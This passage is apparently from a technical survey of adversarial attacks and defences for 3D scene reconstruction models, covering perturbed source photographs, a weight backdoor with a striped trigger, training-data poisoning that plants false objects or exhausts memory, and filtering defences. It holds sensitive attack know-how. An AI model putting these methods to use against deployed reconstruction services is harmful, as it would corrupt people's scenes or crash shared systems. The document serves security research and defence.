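
### Why false density does more harm than false colour

The rendering sum helps explain how such small changes do so much damage. Suppose a ray crosses empty space and then hits a surface with opacity 0.9, so the surface has a weight of 0.9 in the pixel. If the altered photographs make the model predict an opacity of 0.8 at an empty sample in front of the surface, only a fifth of the light gets past that sample. The surface's weight falls to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and most of the pixel's colour now comes from the empty sample.

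A false colour does not change these weights. IBRNet also limits the colour error, because it blends the colours of the matching pixels in the source views. If the blending proportions stay the same, a perturbation budget of 8 levels can shift the blended colour by at most 8 levels.

Fu and colleagues tested this by computing densities and colours from both the clean and the altered photographs and then mixing them. These are the average PSNRs on LLFF, calculated from their results for each scene:

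| Taken from the altered photographs | IBRNet | MVSNeRF |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Colour only | 23.1 | 17.5 |
| Density only | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| Both | 13.1 | 16.6 |

The IBRNet column omits the "leaves" scene because its colour-only score is probably a misprint. That score is 4 dB higher than the clean score and identical to the score of the scene listed next to it.

False density causes nearly all the damage to IBRNet. In MVSNeRF, which predicts colours directly instead of blending them from the photographs, false colour and false density do almost equal damage. False colour did more harm in four of the eight scenes, including "fortress", which shows an object on a table (15.4 dB with false colour, 17.2 dB with false density). False density did much more harm in "room", where the depth varies a lot (15.9 dB with false density, 19.8 dB with false colour). Fu and colleagues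 suggest that accurate density matters more when the geometry is complicated. In both scenes, corrupting one component alone did more damage than corrupting both, so the two errors can partly cancel out.

The experiment splits up the damage from an attack that could corrupt both components. It doesn't show how much damage an attack aimed only at colour could do.

### From one view to the whole scene

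A perturbation computed for one target view has little effect on the others. When Fu and colleagues reused such a perturbation for other cameras, PSNR fell from 23.73 to 23.36 dB for IBRNet and from 23.66 to 21.92 dB for GNT.

The rays from the target camera pass through a limited set of 3D points, and corrupting the model's predictions elsewhere does not help the attack. If the attack places false opacity between that camera and a wall, a camera further to the side sees the same wall through different points, where the attack may have added no opacity.

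An attacker who publishes altered photographs can't know which views people will render, so NeRFool+ tries to spoil all of them. In each step, it picks two known cameras and creates a new one between them. If the two cameras have positions $T_1$ and $T_2$, the new position is

$$T_{\mathrm{new}} = \alpha T_1 + (1 - \alpha)\, T_2$$

with $\alpha$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. The new camera's direction comes from spherical interpolation, which turns smoothly from one camera's direction to the other's. Interpolation keeps the new cameras in positions from which someone might plausibly view the scene, and over many steps their rays cover much more of it.

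NeRFool+ also attacks the geometry directly. The model's estimate of depth along a ray is the same weighted sum as for colour, with each sample's distance $t_i$ in place of its colour:

$$\hat D = \sum_i T_i\,\alpha_i\, t_i$$

If the surface in the earlier example is 3 metres away and the falsely opaque sample is 1 metre away, the estimated depth falls from 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 metres to 0.8 × 1 + 0.18 × 3 = 1.34 metres. The attack maximises the squared difference between the estimated depth and a reference depth, which a separate depth network predicts from the clean rendering. On the scene "fern", this term lowered PSNR by a further 1.92 dB for cameras near the edge of the sampled region. These cameras were the hardest to attack because few interpolated rays pass through the points visible to them.

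With four fixed source views and a budget of 8, the PSNR over all target views averaged 13.7 dB for IBRNet, 14.2 for GNT and 16.1 for MVSNeRF. This is about as low as NeRFool gets when it attacks each view separately. The drop from the clean scores may be slightly overstated. Those clean scores are identical to the ones from the earlier tests, in which IBRNet and GNT chose source views close to each target, and four fixed views would probably give lower clean scores.

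### Adding and removing objects

Ruined renderings are easy to notice. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Generalizable Neural Radiance Fields*, Horváth and Józsa (2023) tried to make IBRNet render a believable but false scene instead. They edited the model's rendering of a view by hand to add, delete or reshape an object. The attack then altered the source views to bring the new rendering as close as possible to the edited picture. The loss covered the whole picture, so the attack also had to leave the rest of the scene intact.

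Horváth and Józsa ran 1,000 gradient steps with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255, and varied how many of the source photographs the attacker could alter. They count an attack as successful if the average pixel distance from the edited picture is below 0.015 and unsuccessful if it is above 0.020. With ten source photographs, the distance was 0.022 when the attacker altered two, 0.016 with four and 0.011 with all ten. They conclude that the attacker needs to alter most of the photographs. This requirement gives some protection when the photographs come from many independent people, but none when they all come from one source.

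The distance is a weak measure of success because it averages over the whole picture and the edited region is small, so it mostly reflects how well the attack preserved the rest. The example pictures are better evidence that the edits appeared. Each attack also targeted a single view. NeRFool's perturbations carried over poorly to other cameras, so a false object might disappear when the viewer moves.

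Horváth and Józsa also tested patches, small squares whose pixels the attacker can set to any values. They placed each patch in the centre of a source view, away from the part of the scene the attack targeted. Patches of 10 × 10 pixels were usually large enough. A small patch can probably affect a distant region because the image network computes the features at each pixel from a wide area around it. They write that patches in four of ten views were generally enough, but even 20 × 20 patches in four views left a distance of 0.017, too high to meet their own threshold for success.

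These patches always sat in the centre of the photograph, and their pattern differed from one photograph to the next. A sticker in a real scene would keep the same pattern but appear at a different place in each photograph. The paper acknowledges both problems, although its conclusion states that the patches' position had little effect.

### Gaussian splatting models

Newer single-pass models output Gaussians. *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, March 2026) attacked three of them, each of which reconstructs a scene from two photographs. DepthSplat requires the camera positions as input, while NoPoSplat and AnySplat do not.

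Their white-box attack is ordinary projected gradient descent with a budget of 8 levels and 50 steps. It renders the scene from the two original camera positions and increases

$$\mathrm{MSE}(I, I^r) + 0.05\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(I, I^r)$$

where $I$ is an input photograph and $I^r$ the rendering from the same position. MSE is the mean squared error. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look by comparing their features inside a trained image network, and a higher value means a greater difference.

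These are the PSNRs on two datasets, RE10K and DL3DV:

| Model | RE10K, clean | RE10K, attacked | DL3DV, clean | DL3DV, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 21.09 | 6.82 | 22.21 | 6.54 |
| NoPoSplat | 22.50 | 8.82 | 21.91 | 11.44 |
| AnySplat | 18.94 | 10.20 | 19.34 | 14.43 |

A plain mid-grey image has a PSNR of at least 6.0 dB against any photograph, so DepthSplat's renderings were close to worthless. The other two models estimate the camera positions themselves, and Qiao and colleagues observed that the attack can shift the whole coordinate system. The program then renders the scene from the wrong position, which lowers PSNR even if the reconstructed scene is intact. This may explain part of the two models' drop in PSNR.

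The attack ruins renderings from new views even though it never uses those views. NeRFool's single-view perturbations didn't affect other views in the same way. One likely reason for the difference is that a Gaussian splatting model outputs one set of Gaussians for all views, while IBRNet predicts densities separately for each ray.

Qiao and colleagues also designed two attacks that need only the model's renderings. A photograph has too many pixels for a random search, so both attacks use the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, which represents each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a combination of 64 patterns, from smooth to finely detailed. The attacks change only the nine smoothest patterns, which cuts the number of values to search by a factor of seven, to 27,648 for a 256 × 256 colour photograph.

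The first attack estimates the gradient from random changes, much as the label-only attacks on point clouds do. It tries 40 changes, each in both directions, and weights each one by the difference between the two losses instead of by whether a label is wrong. The second attack, which doesn't estimate a gradient, tries 40 changes drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the 20 that do the most damage, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards them before drawing again.

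The table compares LPIPS on RE10K after each attack. The last column gives the LPIPS for the more damaging of two perturbations, each computed with white-box access to one of the other two models.

| Model | No attack | Gradient estimate | Candidate search | White-box | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 0.228 | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.594 | 0.406 |
| NoPoSplat | 0.165 | 0.417 | 0.549 | 0.692 | 0.310 |
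| AnySplat | 0.271 | 0.588 | 0.561 | 0.658 | 0.454 |

By this measure, the better of the two query attacks causes most of the damage that the white-box attack causes. Qiao and colleagues call their attacks query-efficient, but they are efficient only compared with searching all the pixels. They ran 10,000 iterations. If every iteration uses the full set of samples, as their algorithms specify, the first attack makes 800,000 queries for one pair of photographs and the second makes 400,000. The score-based attack on point-cloud classifiers needed a few hundred at most. So many queries are to be expected, because a gradient estimated from 40 random directions in 27,648 dimensions is almost at right angles to the true gradient. An operator who limits or monitors queries could probably stop either attack.

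Qiao and colleagues conclude that transfer attacks don't work well on these models. The PSNR results support this, since no transferred perturbation lowered PSNR by more than 1.1 dB. The LPIPS results are less reassuring, with increases of 68% to 88% in the last column. Some of that increase may be the added noise showing up in the rendering, but the comparison has no row for random noise of the same size. Qiao and colleagues also tested transfer with only a plain gradient attack. On point clouds, transfer rates were similarly low until researchers designed attacks to transfer.

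The damage seems to increase abruptly as the budget grows. In one RE10K scene, the gradient-estimating attack reduced DepthSplat's PSNR to 23.65 dB with a budget of 2 levels and to 5.96 dB with 4. PSNR was higher with 16 levels than with 8 because the rendering had turned almost completely white and the scene contained many near-white pixels.

### Attacking without a new search for each scene

All of these attacks start from scratch for each set of photographs. In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead train a network that outputs the perturbations directly. Their target, VGGT, predicts camera positions, depth maps and a point cloud from a set of photographs in one pass, but it isn't a radiance-field model.

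The attacking network, MVAP-G, processes all the photographs together, so its change to each one can depend on the others. It is trained to minimise the average distance of VGGT's predicted points from the origin, which makes the reconstruction collapse towards a single point. Training took about 20 days on one GPU. After that, an attack takes 50 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 25 to 200 seconds for running gradient steps separately on each scene.

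The Chamfer distance between the point clouds from the clean and altered photographs measures the damage. With eight photographs per scene from CO3D, a dataset of common objects, MVAP-G produced a distance of 2.011 and 20 gradient steps produced 1.958. A universal perturbation, which is one fixed pattern applied to every photograph, produced 0.671, the same as random noise.

On LLFF with 25 photographs, 20 gradient steps did slightly more damage than MVAP-G (1.925 against 1.910), although Song and colleagues say that MVAP-G does the most in every test. Their plot shows that gradient steps need more than 25 iterations to match MVAP-G's loss, so the comparison stops too early. MVAP-G's clear advantage is speed. Its changes are fairly large, since the altered photographs have a PSNR of 29.8 dB, or a typical change of just over 8 levels per pixel. NeRFool's typical change would reach 8 only if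 it used its full budget on every pixel.

The same kind of attack can protect the owner of a photograph. *Geometry Cloak* (2024) adds invisible changes to a copyrighted image so that TGS, another single-pass model, produces a broken reconstruction. It uses gradient steps to find changes that move the reconstructed points towards a chosen pattern, so the owner can recognise that someone used the image without permission.

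### A trigger hidden in the model's weights

Most users of a single-pass model download its weights instead of training it themselves, and an attacker may have changed those weights. In *GhostSplat*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) altered a model in this way to give it a backdoor. The model works normally on ordinary photographs, but it adds or removes something in the scene when the photographs contain a trigger, which is a faint striped pattern.

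The attacker installs the backdoor by fine-tuning the public weights on training examples, half of which contain the trigger. For these, the attacker picks a 3D point in the scene, calculates where it would appear in each target view, and paints the false content there. The model learns to reproduce the painted views when the input photographs contain the trigger, and the true views when they are clean or contain other patterns.

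The backdoor failed completely when Gao and colleagues painted the content at a fixed place in each image instead of tying it to the 3D point, because no single object in the scene could be consistent with all the views. Using the 3D point keeps the false content in place as the viewer moves. The targeted attack on IBRNet was never shown to do this.

The trigger changes each pixel by at most 3% of the full range, or about 8 levels. On pixelSplat, it made a coloured object appear in 96% of 200 new scenes, and the object never appeared without the trigger. The attack succeeded less often on DepthSplat (79%) and MVSplat (75%), each tested on about 40 scenes. Most of the failures on pixelSplat were in scenes where the two cameras pointed in quite different directions.

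These models estimate depth by matching features between photographs, and the trigger seems to interfere with the matching. At the chosen point, the trigger raised the probability MVSplat assigned to depths near the attacker's target from 1.5% to 8.2%. Removing content worked in all 20 scenes tested, but it left a dark hole that a person would probably notice. A robot that relies on depth might not notice it, because the estimated depth at the hole rose to a median of 13 times its true value.

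The attacker has to get both the altered weights and the trigger to the victim, which is a demanding requirement. But one fixed pattern then works on scenes the attacker has never seen, with no computation for each scene.

Checking that the views agree didn't help, because the false object is consistent across them. A filter that removed the trigger's frequencies stopped the attack but lowered quality by 5.9 dB, and a trigger at a different frequency worked despite the filter 90% of the time. Fine-tuning pixelSplat on clean data removed the backdoor with no measured loss of quality, but only at a high learning rate. At a third of that rate, the trigger still worked in 60% to 80% of scenes.

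### Adversarial training

Some kinds of fine-tuning can also help against altered photographs, but ordinary fine-tuning makes the model more vulnerable. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned IBRNet on each LLFF scene, its average PSNR rose from 23.7 to 26.0 dB on clean photographs but fell from 13.3 to 12.6 dB under the NeRFool attack. They suspect that the fine-tuned model overfits to the scene.

They then tried adversarial training with perturbed source views, either in pretraining, when the model learns from many scenes, or in fine-tuning on a single scene. The table gives average PSNRs, over four LLFF scenes for pretraining and all eight for fine-tuning:

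| Model and training | Clean photographs | Under NeRFool |
|---|---|---|
| GNT, ordinary pretraining | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| GNT, adversarial pretraining | 24.4 | 22.0 |
| IBRNet, ordinary fine-tuning | 26.0 | 12.6 |
| IBRNet, adversarial fine-tuning | 25.7 | 25.4 |
| GNT, ordinary fine-tuning | 27.4 | 12.4 |
| GNT, adversarial fine-tuning | 27.7 | 26.9 |

Adversarial pretraining recovers about two thirds of the loss but lowers quality on clean photographs by 1 dB. Adversarial fine-tuning recovers nearly all of the loss and slightly improves GNT on clean photographs in seven of the eight scenes. Fu and colleagues suggest that the perturbations act as extra training data and reduce overfitting.

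However, fine-tuning gives up the main benefit of a single-pass model because it requires training on every new scene. It also needs trusted photographs of the scene, and a defender who has those could reconstruct the scene from them instead. Adversarial pretraining is therefore the more useful defence, although it protects less.

Fu and colleagues tested the defended models only against NeRFool, with four source views and the same budget of 8 that they used in adversarial pretraining. They report no results for these models against NeRFool+, larger budgets, patches or targeted attacks. An attack that left fine-tuned IBRNet at 12.6 dB lowers its score by only 0.3 dB after adversarial pretraining. A change that large should be checked with attacks that don't use the defended model's gradients, since such attacks exposed weaknesses in adversarially trained point-cloud classifiers. Qiao and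 colleagues developed query attacks that would be suitable, but tested them only on undefended models.

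## Poisoning the photographs used to train a scene

Fitting a scene from scratch takes thousands of training steps, and an attacker who alters the photographs has to predict how the finished scene will turn out. This gives a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta_v \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} A\big(\theta^*(\delta)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\delta) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_v \ell\big(\hat I(\theta, v),\ I_v + \delta_v\big)$$

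Here $\theta$ is everything the victim fits (network weights or Gaussians), $\hat I(\theta, v)$ is the rendering from camera $v$, and $\ell$ is the training loss. In the inner level, the victim trains as usual on the altered photographs $I_v + \delta_v$. In the outer level, the attacker chooses the changes $\delta_v$ so that the trained scene scores well on the attacker's objective $A$.

Computing an exact gradient would require tracing every pixel's effect through the whole training run, which might take 30,000 steps for Gaussian splatting and 200,000 for an original NeRF. Gaussian splatting also adds and deletes Gaussians during training, and those decisions have no useful gradient.

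The usual shortcut is to fit a surrogate, a private copy of the scene. The attacker moves this copy closer to the attack's goal, renders it from the original camera positions, and clips each rendering so that its pixels stay within the allowed distance of the original photograph. The attacker can then train the copy on the new photographs and repeat. Because the changes all come from one 3D scene, they are roughly consistent across views, so the victim's model can fit them together.

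### An illusion visible from one camera position

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *IPA-NeRF*, tried to make a NeRF show a false picture from one camera position, the backdoor view, and the true scene from everywhere else. Each round of their attack copies the victim's current network and trains the copy for ten steps to show the false picture $B$ from the backdoor view $v'$. The copy minimises

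$$\lVert \hat I(\theta', v') - B \rVert^2 + \sum_{v \in N(v')} \lVert \hat I(\theta', v) - I_v \rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the views $N(v')$, 13° and 15° to the side, close to the true scene. The attack then renders new training photographs from the copy, clips the pixel changes to 32 levels out of 255, and trains the victim on them for 200 ordinary steps.

These are the average PSNRs in decibels for eight synthetic objects and two false pictures, the Earth and one called "Starry":

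| Views | No attack | Earth | Starry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor view, compared with the false picture | – | 25.08 | 19.27 |
| Photographed views | 30.89 | 32.26 | 31.52 |
| New test views | 29.79 | 26.89 | 26.10 |
| Views 13° and 15° from the backdoor | – | 22.37 | 19.41 |

Jiang and colleagues say that the attack doesn't affect other views, but the squared error on new test views roughly doubled. Renderings of the photographed views show no damage, so an owner who compared the renderings only with the original photographs would notice nothing. The budget of 32 levels is four times the one Fu and colleagues used for NeRFool, but a smaller one also works to some extent. On a Lego model, lowering it to 8 levels reduced the Earth's PSNR only from 25.24 to 23.95 dB.

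The attacker also needs access to the victim's training process. The algorithm reads the network and replaces the victim's photographs 1,000 times during training, and it leaves the true photograph from the backdoor view out of the training loss. Someone who can only upload photographs cannot do these things. The conference paper reports no test in which a victim trains from the start on a fixed set of altered photographs.

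Gaussian splatting resists this kind of attack better. In *StealthAttack*, Ke, Xie and colleagues (2025) adapted IPA-NeRF to it and tested the adapted attack on Mip-NeRF 360, a set of real scenes photographed from all around. The PSNR of the false object was 13.23 dB, compared with 13.21 dB without an attack. Simply pasting the object into one training photograph gave 13.22 dB, because the object conflicts with all the others.

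Their own attack plants the object in the point cloud from which training starts. It first reconstructs the scene normally, divides the space into cells and estimates how much material surrounds each position $x$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} K_h(x - c_s)\,\rho_s$$

Here $S$ is the set of cells, $\rho_s$ is the total opacity of the Gaussians in cell $s$, $c_s$ is the cell's centre, and $K_h$ is a bell curve of width $h$. For each pixel of the false object, the attack follows the ray from the target camera up to the real surface and places a Gaussian of that pixel's colour where $f$ is lowest along the ray. The pieces of the object may lie at many different depths, but they line up when seen from the target camera.

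The goal is to find places that the other cameras can't see, because they lie outside the picture or behind something solid. But the search looks for empty space, and an empty spot, such as the middle of a room, can still be visible to every camera.

A second component adds strong random noise to all the other photographs during training and gradually reduces it to zero. This weakens the evidence against the false object while the scene is taking shape. Ke and colleagues count an attack as successful if the object's PSNR exceeds 25 dB and the other views lose no more than 3 dB. On seven Mip-NeRF 360 scenes, the components contributed as follows:

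| Changes made by the attacker | PSNR of the object | PSNR of other views | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 13.22 | 29.46 | 0 of 7 |
| Photograph and noise | 13.31 | 27.79 | 0 of 7 |
| Photograph and starting points | 26.01 | 29.40 | 6 of 7 |
| All three | 27.04 | 27.76 | 7 of 7 |

The planted points account for nearly all of the attack's effect. The noise makes the object slightly clearer but lowers the quality of the other views by 1.6 dB, and adding it requires control of the training program. The starting points are easier to tamper with if the attacker publishes a ready-made dataset that includes them. The attack can't work if the victim computes them from the photographs, as victims usually do.

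Changing the width $h$ from 0.1 to 10 altered the object's PSNR by only 0.15 dB, so the exact density estimate hardly matters. A simpler rule, such as placing all the points close to the target camera, might work just as well, but the main experiments don't include one.

The attack gets much harder when many cameras cover the same area. On the Free dataset, the object reached 29.94 dB for the target views with the least coverage and 17.53 dB for those with the most. In the hardest case, IPA-NeRF scored slightly higher (17.95 dB) against Instant-NGP, a fast kind of NeRF, although Ke and colleagues say their method is better on all measures. Their method averaged 21.33 dB on Tanks and Temples, a set of real indoor and outdoor scenes, which is below their own threshold for success.

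### Using up the trainer's memory and time

Training adds Gaussians wherever the existing ones can't reproduce the photographs, so an attacker can alter the photographs to overload the computer instead of spoiling the rendered picture. *Poison-splat* (Lu et al., 2024) sets the aim $A$ to the computing resources that training uses. A company that fits scenes from customers' uploads would be an obvious target, because a training job crashes if it runs out of memory.

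The cost itself is hard to differentiate, so the attack raises the total variation of the pictures instead. In its simplest form, this adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(I) = \sum_{i,j} |I_{i+1,j} - I_{i,j}| + |I_{i,j+1} - I_{i,j}|$$

A plain wall whose pixels all have the value 100 has a total variation of zero, and a few large Gaussians can represent it. If the attacker adds a fine checkerboard of plus and minus 16 levels, every pixel differs from its neighbours by 32, and reproducing the pattern takes many small Gaussians. A surrogate scene keeps such patterns roughly consistent between views.

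Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Defense Against Resource-Targeting Attack in 3D Gaussian Splatting*, ran the attack with its original code and a budget of 16 levels. Each cell gives the average without and with the attack:

| Dataset | Gaussians (millions) | Peak memory (GB) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and Temples (21 scenes) | 1.75 / 2.89 | 7.4 / 11.3 | 14.0 / 18.7 |
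| Synthetic objects (8) | 0.29 / 0.72 | 2.5 / 9.8 | 6.3 / 10.0 |
| Mip-NeRF 360 (9 scenes) | 3.19 / 7.05 | 12.5 / 24.4 | 24.7 / 40.6 |

The increase in memory use varied widely between scenes. A synthetic hot dog scene needed 12 times as much memory, while a palace scene needed only 4% more. In Mip-NeRF 360, the number of Gaussians grew by a factor of 3.7 to 4.8 in the four indoor scenes but only 1.4 to 2.3 in the five outdoor ones. Grass and leaves already need many small Gaussians, so smooth walls and tables probably give the attacker more room to add them. Memory use for one indoor scene rose from 11.5 to 45.7 GB, nearly filling the experiment's 48 GB graphics card.

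The attack also works on Scaffold-GS, a different version of Gaussian splatting that it wasn't computed for. It multiplied the number of Gaussians by 1.55 to 3.73, although training took only 8% to 31% longer.

An operator could cap the number of Gaussians, but no single cap suits every scene. When Chen and colleagues set the cap at 0.8 million, the PSNR of a poisoned garden scene fell from 24.63 to 18.99 dB. A bicycle scene uses 5.8 million Gaussians without any attack, but a cap that high would let a poisoned bonsai scene grow from 1.3 million to 5.8 million, almost as many as the 6.1 million it reaches with no cap. Limiting each job's memory and time would at least stop one customer's upload from disrupting other customers' jobs.

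### Filtering out the added detail

Poison-splat adds mostly fine detail, and two defences from early 2026 try to remove it. *DefenseSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) filters the photographs before training. A wavelet transform splits each photograph into a smooth, half-resolution picture and three sets of fine detail. The defence sets the detail to zero and reverses the transform. With the simplest wavelet, this replaces each block of 2 × 2 pixels with its average, so the checkerboard on the wall disappears.

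Some coarser false texture gets past the first part of the defence. Training tends to blur this texture where it differs between views. But training fits texture that is consistent across views with long, thin Gaussians, so the second part penalises Gaussians whose three axes have very unequal lengths.

The table gives the results of the full method at a budget of 16 levels:

| | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended | Poisoned, no defence | Poisoned, defended |
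|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mip-NeRF 360, PSNR | 29.06 | 28.79 | 25.18 | 27.47 |
| Mip-NeRF 360, Gaussians (millions) | 2.62 | 1.79 | 5.91 | 2.16 |
| Tanks and Temples, PSNR | 28.06 | 27.33 | 24.88 | 26.42 |
| Tanks and Temples, Gaussians (millions) | 1.56 | 0.94 | 2.76 | 1.01 |

DefenseSplat removes the extra Gaussians and recovers about half of the lost quality, or slightly more on Mip-NeRF 360. On clean scenes, it lowers the PSNR by 0.3 to 0.7 dB. A refinement that keeps details found in neighbouring photographs raises the PSNR by only 0.02 dB.

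Some of the paper's figures need checking. It lists the same memory use for clean and poisoned Mip-NeRF 360 scenes, which is probably a copying error. A separate table for Tanks and Temples gives a defended PSNR of 25.03 dB for the same budget, not 26.42 dB. In that table, the defence weakens against larger changes. The defended PSNR falls to 23.61 dB at 32 levels and 19.38 dB at 64, compared with 20.36 and 15.55 dB without a defence.

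Chen and colleagues leave the photographs alone and delete suspicious Gaussians during training. Their method relies on the fact that a narrow Gaussian can represent finer detail than a wide one. If $\sigma$ is a Gaussian's width along its thinnest axis, its weight is

$$W = \big(1 - e^{-2\pi^2 t^2 \sigma^2}\big)^2, \qquad t = 8$$

A Gaussian with a width of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.92, and one with a width of 0.01 gets 0.014. The defence scores each Gaussian by multiplying its weight by the number of training rays that hit it. Every 100 steps, it deletes the 3% to 5% of Gaussians with the lowest scores, which are thin and rarely seen.

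Using the thinnest axis gives a flat disc on a wall a low weight, even though the disc represents a real, smooth surface. Qiao and colleagues designed their penalty to spare such discs because the discs matter for large smooth areas. Here, the number of rays probably offsets the low weight for the biggest discs.

The second part of the method by Chen and colleagues examines the rendered pictures. Poisoned pictures have fine detail that runs mainly in a few directions, while in clean ones it is spread more evenly. The defence sorts the high-frequency energy into $B = 36$ directions, calculates the share $P_b$ in each, and adds the loss

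$$1 + \frac{1}{\log B} \sum_b P_b \log P_b$$

This is zero if all directions have equal shares and 1 if one direction has the entire share. Another term lowers total variation, directly opposing the attack. Deleting Gaussians without either term reduced the poisoned bonsai scene from 6.1 to 1.7 million Gaussians, and the full method reduced it to 1.0 million. Chen and colleagues switched both terms off together, so it isn't clear whether the directional loss adds much to the smoothing term.

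The full defence brought the average number of Gaussians below the clean level on all three datasets. Training still took 10% to 35% longer than on clean photographs, and memory use on the synthetic objects stayed 68% above normal. The main paper's nine example scenes gained 0.1 to 1.9 dB over undefended training on poisoned photographs.

It is harder to judge how much the method harms clean scenes, because it keeps deleting Gaussians even when there is no attack. On clean Mip-NeRF 360 scenes, it left between a quarter and just over half of the Gaussians. This saves memory, but the effect on picture quality is reported only in the supplement, not in the main paper.

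### Attackers who know about the filter

Chen and colleagues tested larger budgets and a different victim program, but they report no attack designed to evade their defence in the main paper. An attacker trying to evade it could run the same deletion rule in the surrogate scene, or spread the added detail evenly over all directions to keep the directional loss low.

DefenseSplat's evaluation includes a test called an adaptive attack, which comes from an earlier defence, *RemedyGS* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026). As Qiao and colleagues describe it, the attack maximises

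$$\mathrm{TV}(I') + \beta\, M(I, I')$$

where $M$ is the mutual information between the clean photographs $I$ and the poisoned ones $I'$. This rewards changes that keep the photographs similar to the originals, but the formula doesn't include the wavelet filter, so it isn't an adaptive attack in the sense used for point-cloud purifiers.

The results are also less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that the defence is effective. On a synthetic chair, with $\beta = 1$, the defence reduced the computing load by cutting the number of Gaussians from 890,000 to 201,000, fewer than the 440,000 in the clean scene. But it barely improved image quality, raising the PSNR only from 30.14 to 30.31 dB, compared with 39.08 dB for the clean scene.

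A real adaptive attack looks easy to build, because the wavelet filter is a fixed linear operation with a simple gradient. The attacker could maximise the total variation that remains after filtering. If the filter averages blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, a checkerboard made of such blocks passes through unchanged. This pattern has half the total variation of a one-pixel checkerboard at the same budget, so the filter would still weaken the attack.

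RemedyGS uses a neural network to restore the clean photographs, and the network is also trained to make its results resemble natural pictures. Li, Liu and colleagues report that it withstands white-box, black-box and adaptive attacks. On Scaffold-GS, according to the *RemedyGS* supplement, image quality was more than 1 dB higher than with simple defences, with similar protection against increased computation. If its adaptive test is the one Qiao and colleagues describe, nobody has shown how well the network works against an attacker who computes gradients through it.

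### Photographs that resist reconstruction

Someone who posts pictures of their home may not want strangers to turn them into a 3D model. The owner can then act as the attacker, altering the photographs to make the reconstruction as bad as possible while keeping them normal in appearance. *Shielding the Unseen* (Wu, Feng and Huang, 2023) does this for NeRFs. Geometry Cloak has the same purpose for single-pass models.

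Wu, Feng and Huang's method shifts pixels slightly within each photograph instead of changing their colours, and chooses the shifts using projected gradient descent. They also treat the task as a two-level problem, because the shifts have to cause damage after the NeRF has trained on the altered photographs.

Small shifts matter because a NeRF works out depth from where the same point appears in different photographs. Suppose two cameras stand 50 centimetres apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and look at a point 5 metres away. The point's positions in the two pictures differ by 100 pixels. If the owner shifts the point by one pixel in one picture, reducing the difference to 99, it appears 5 centimetres further away. With many cameras and inconsistent shifts, the rays no longer meet at a single surface.

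Wu, Feng and Huang tested the method on 29 real scenes and report that it significantly impaired the reconstructions. Neither DefenseSplat nor the spectral defence was tested against it. Both are designed to detect excess fine detail, and a filter that averages small blocks wouldn't move a displaced edge back into place.

The owner is still at a disadvantage, because a published photograph can't be updated, while anyone who downloads it can spend years trying new ways to remove the protection. The protection also covers only the owner's pictures. It may work for the inside of a house that nobody else has photographed, but not for a building with thousands of other photographs online.

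## Scenes built to fool the models that look at them

A radiance field can render well and still be an attack if its images fool a classifier or detector. Developers who use rendered scenes to train or test robots and self-driving cars are the obvious targets.

### From the victim's loss back to the scene

Let $\theta$ be the scene's parameters, $v$ the camera position and direction, and $C_p$ the colour of pixel $p$. If the victim model has loss $L$ on the rendered image, the attacker's gradient is

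$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_p \frac{\partial L}{\partial C_p}\,\frac{\partial C_p}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor comes from the victim and is the same gradient that an ordinary image attack uses. The second comes from the rendering sum. For the colour $\mathbf{c}_i$ and opacity $\alpha_i$ of one sample on the pixel's ray, it is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \mathbf{c}_i} = T_i\,\alpha_i, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial \alpha_i} = T_i\,(\mathbf{c}_i - B_i)$$

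where $B_i$ is the colour that the samples behind this one would produce by themselves. Changing a sample's colour therefore affects the pixel in proportion to the sample's weight. Changing its opacity has no effect if it has the same colour as whatever lies behind it. Gradients for shape pass through the opacities, and gradients for the camera use $v$ in place of $\theta$, since moving the camera changes which points each ray passes through.

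### Moving the camera

The attacker can leave the object alone and look for angles from which the classifier gets it wrong. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, fit a NeRF to photographs of an object and search over three rotations and three shifts of the camera. They look for a whole range of bad viewpoints instead of one, because nobody can hold a camera in exactly the right place and the NeRF differs slightly from the real object. If $p$ is a probability distribution over viewpoints, they maximise

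$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)), y)\big] + \lambda H(p)$$

where $R(v)$ is the rendered image, $f$ the classifier and $y$ the correct label. The entropy $H(p)$ is larger when the distribution is more spread out.

The whole pipeline is differentiable, but backpropagating through it takes too much memory. A 400 × 400 image with 128 samples per ray needs about 20 million evaluations of the NeRF, and storing the intermediate results for the gradient would take more than 300 GB. ViewFool instead estimates the gradient from queries. In each round it draws 50 viewpoints from a distribution, renders them, and moves the centre of the distribution towards those with a high loss. Over 100 rounds, this takes 5,000 renderings. The attacker needs the classifier's output probabilities and photographs of the object, but not the classifier's weights.

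Dong and colleagues tested this on 100 computer-made 3D models. They call one set of results "real", but these come from images of the original 3D models, not photographs. The table gives the share of images that each classifier got wrong:

| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| NeRF, random viewpoints | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| NeRF, viewpoints from the learned distribution | 88.8% | 82.1% |
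| NeRF, centre of the distribution | 98% | 92% |
| Original 3D model, same centre | 91% | 88% |

The classifiers were wrong about half the time even from random viewpoints, compared with about 20% of the time on the images used to fit the NeRFs. So the permitted range already includes many awkward angles, and the search raises the error rate by roughly another 35 percentage points. Dong and colleagues say people can still recognise the objects, but they don't test this in the main paper.

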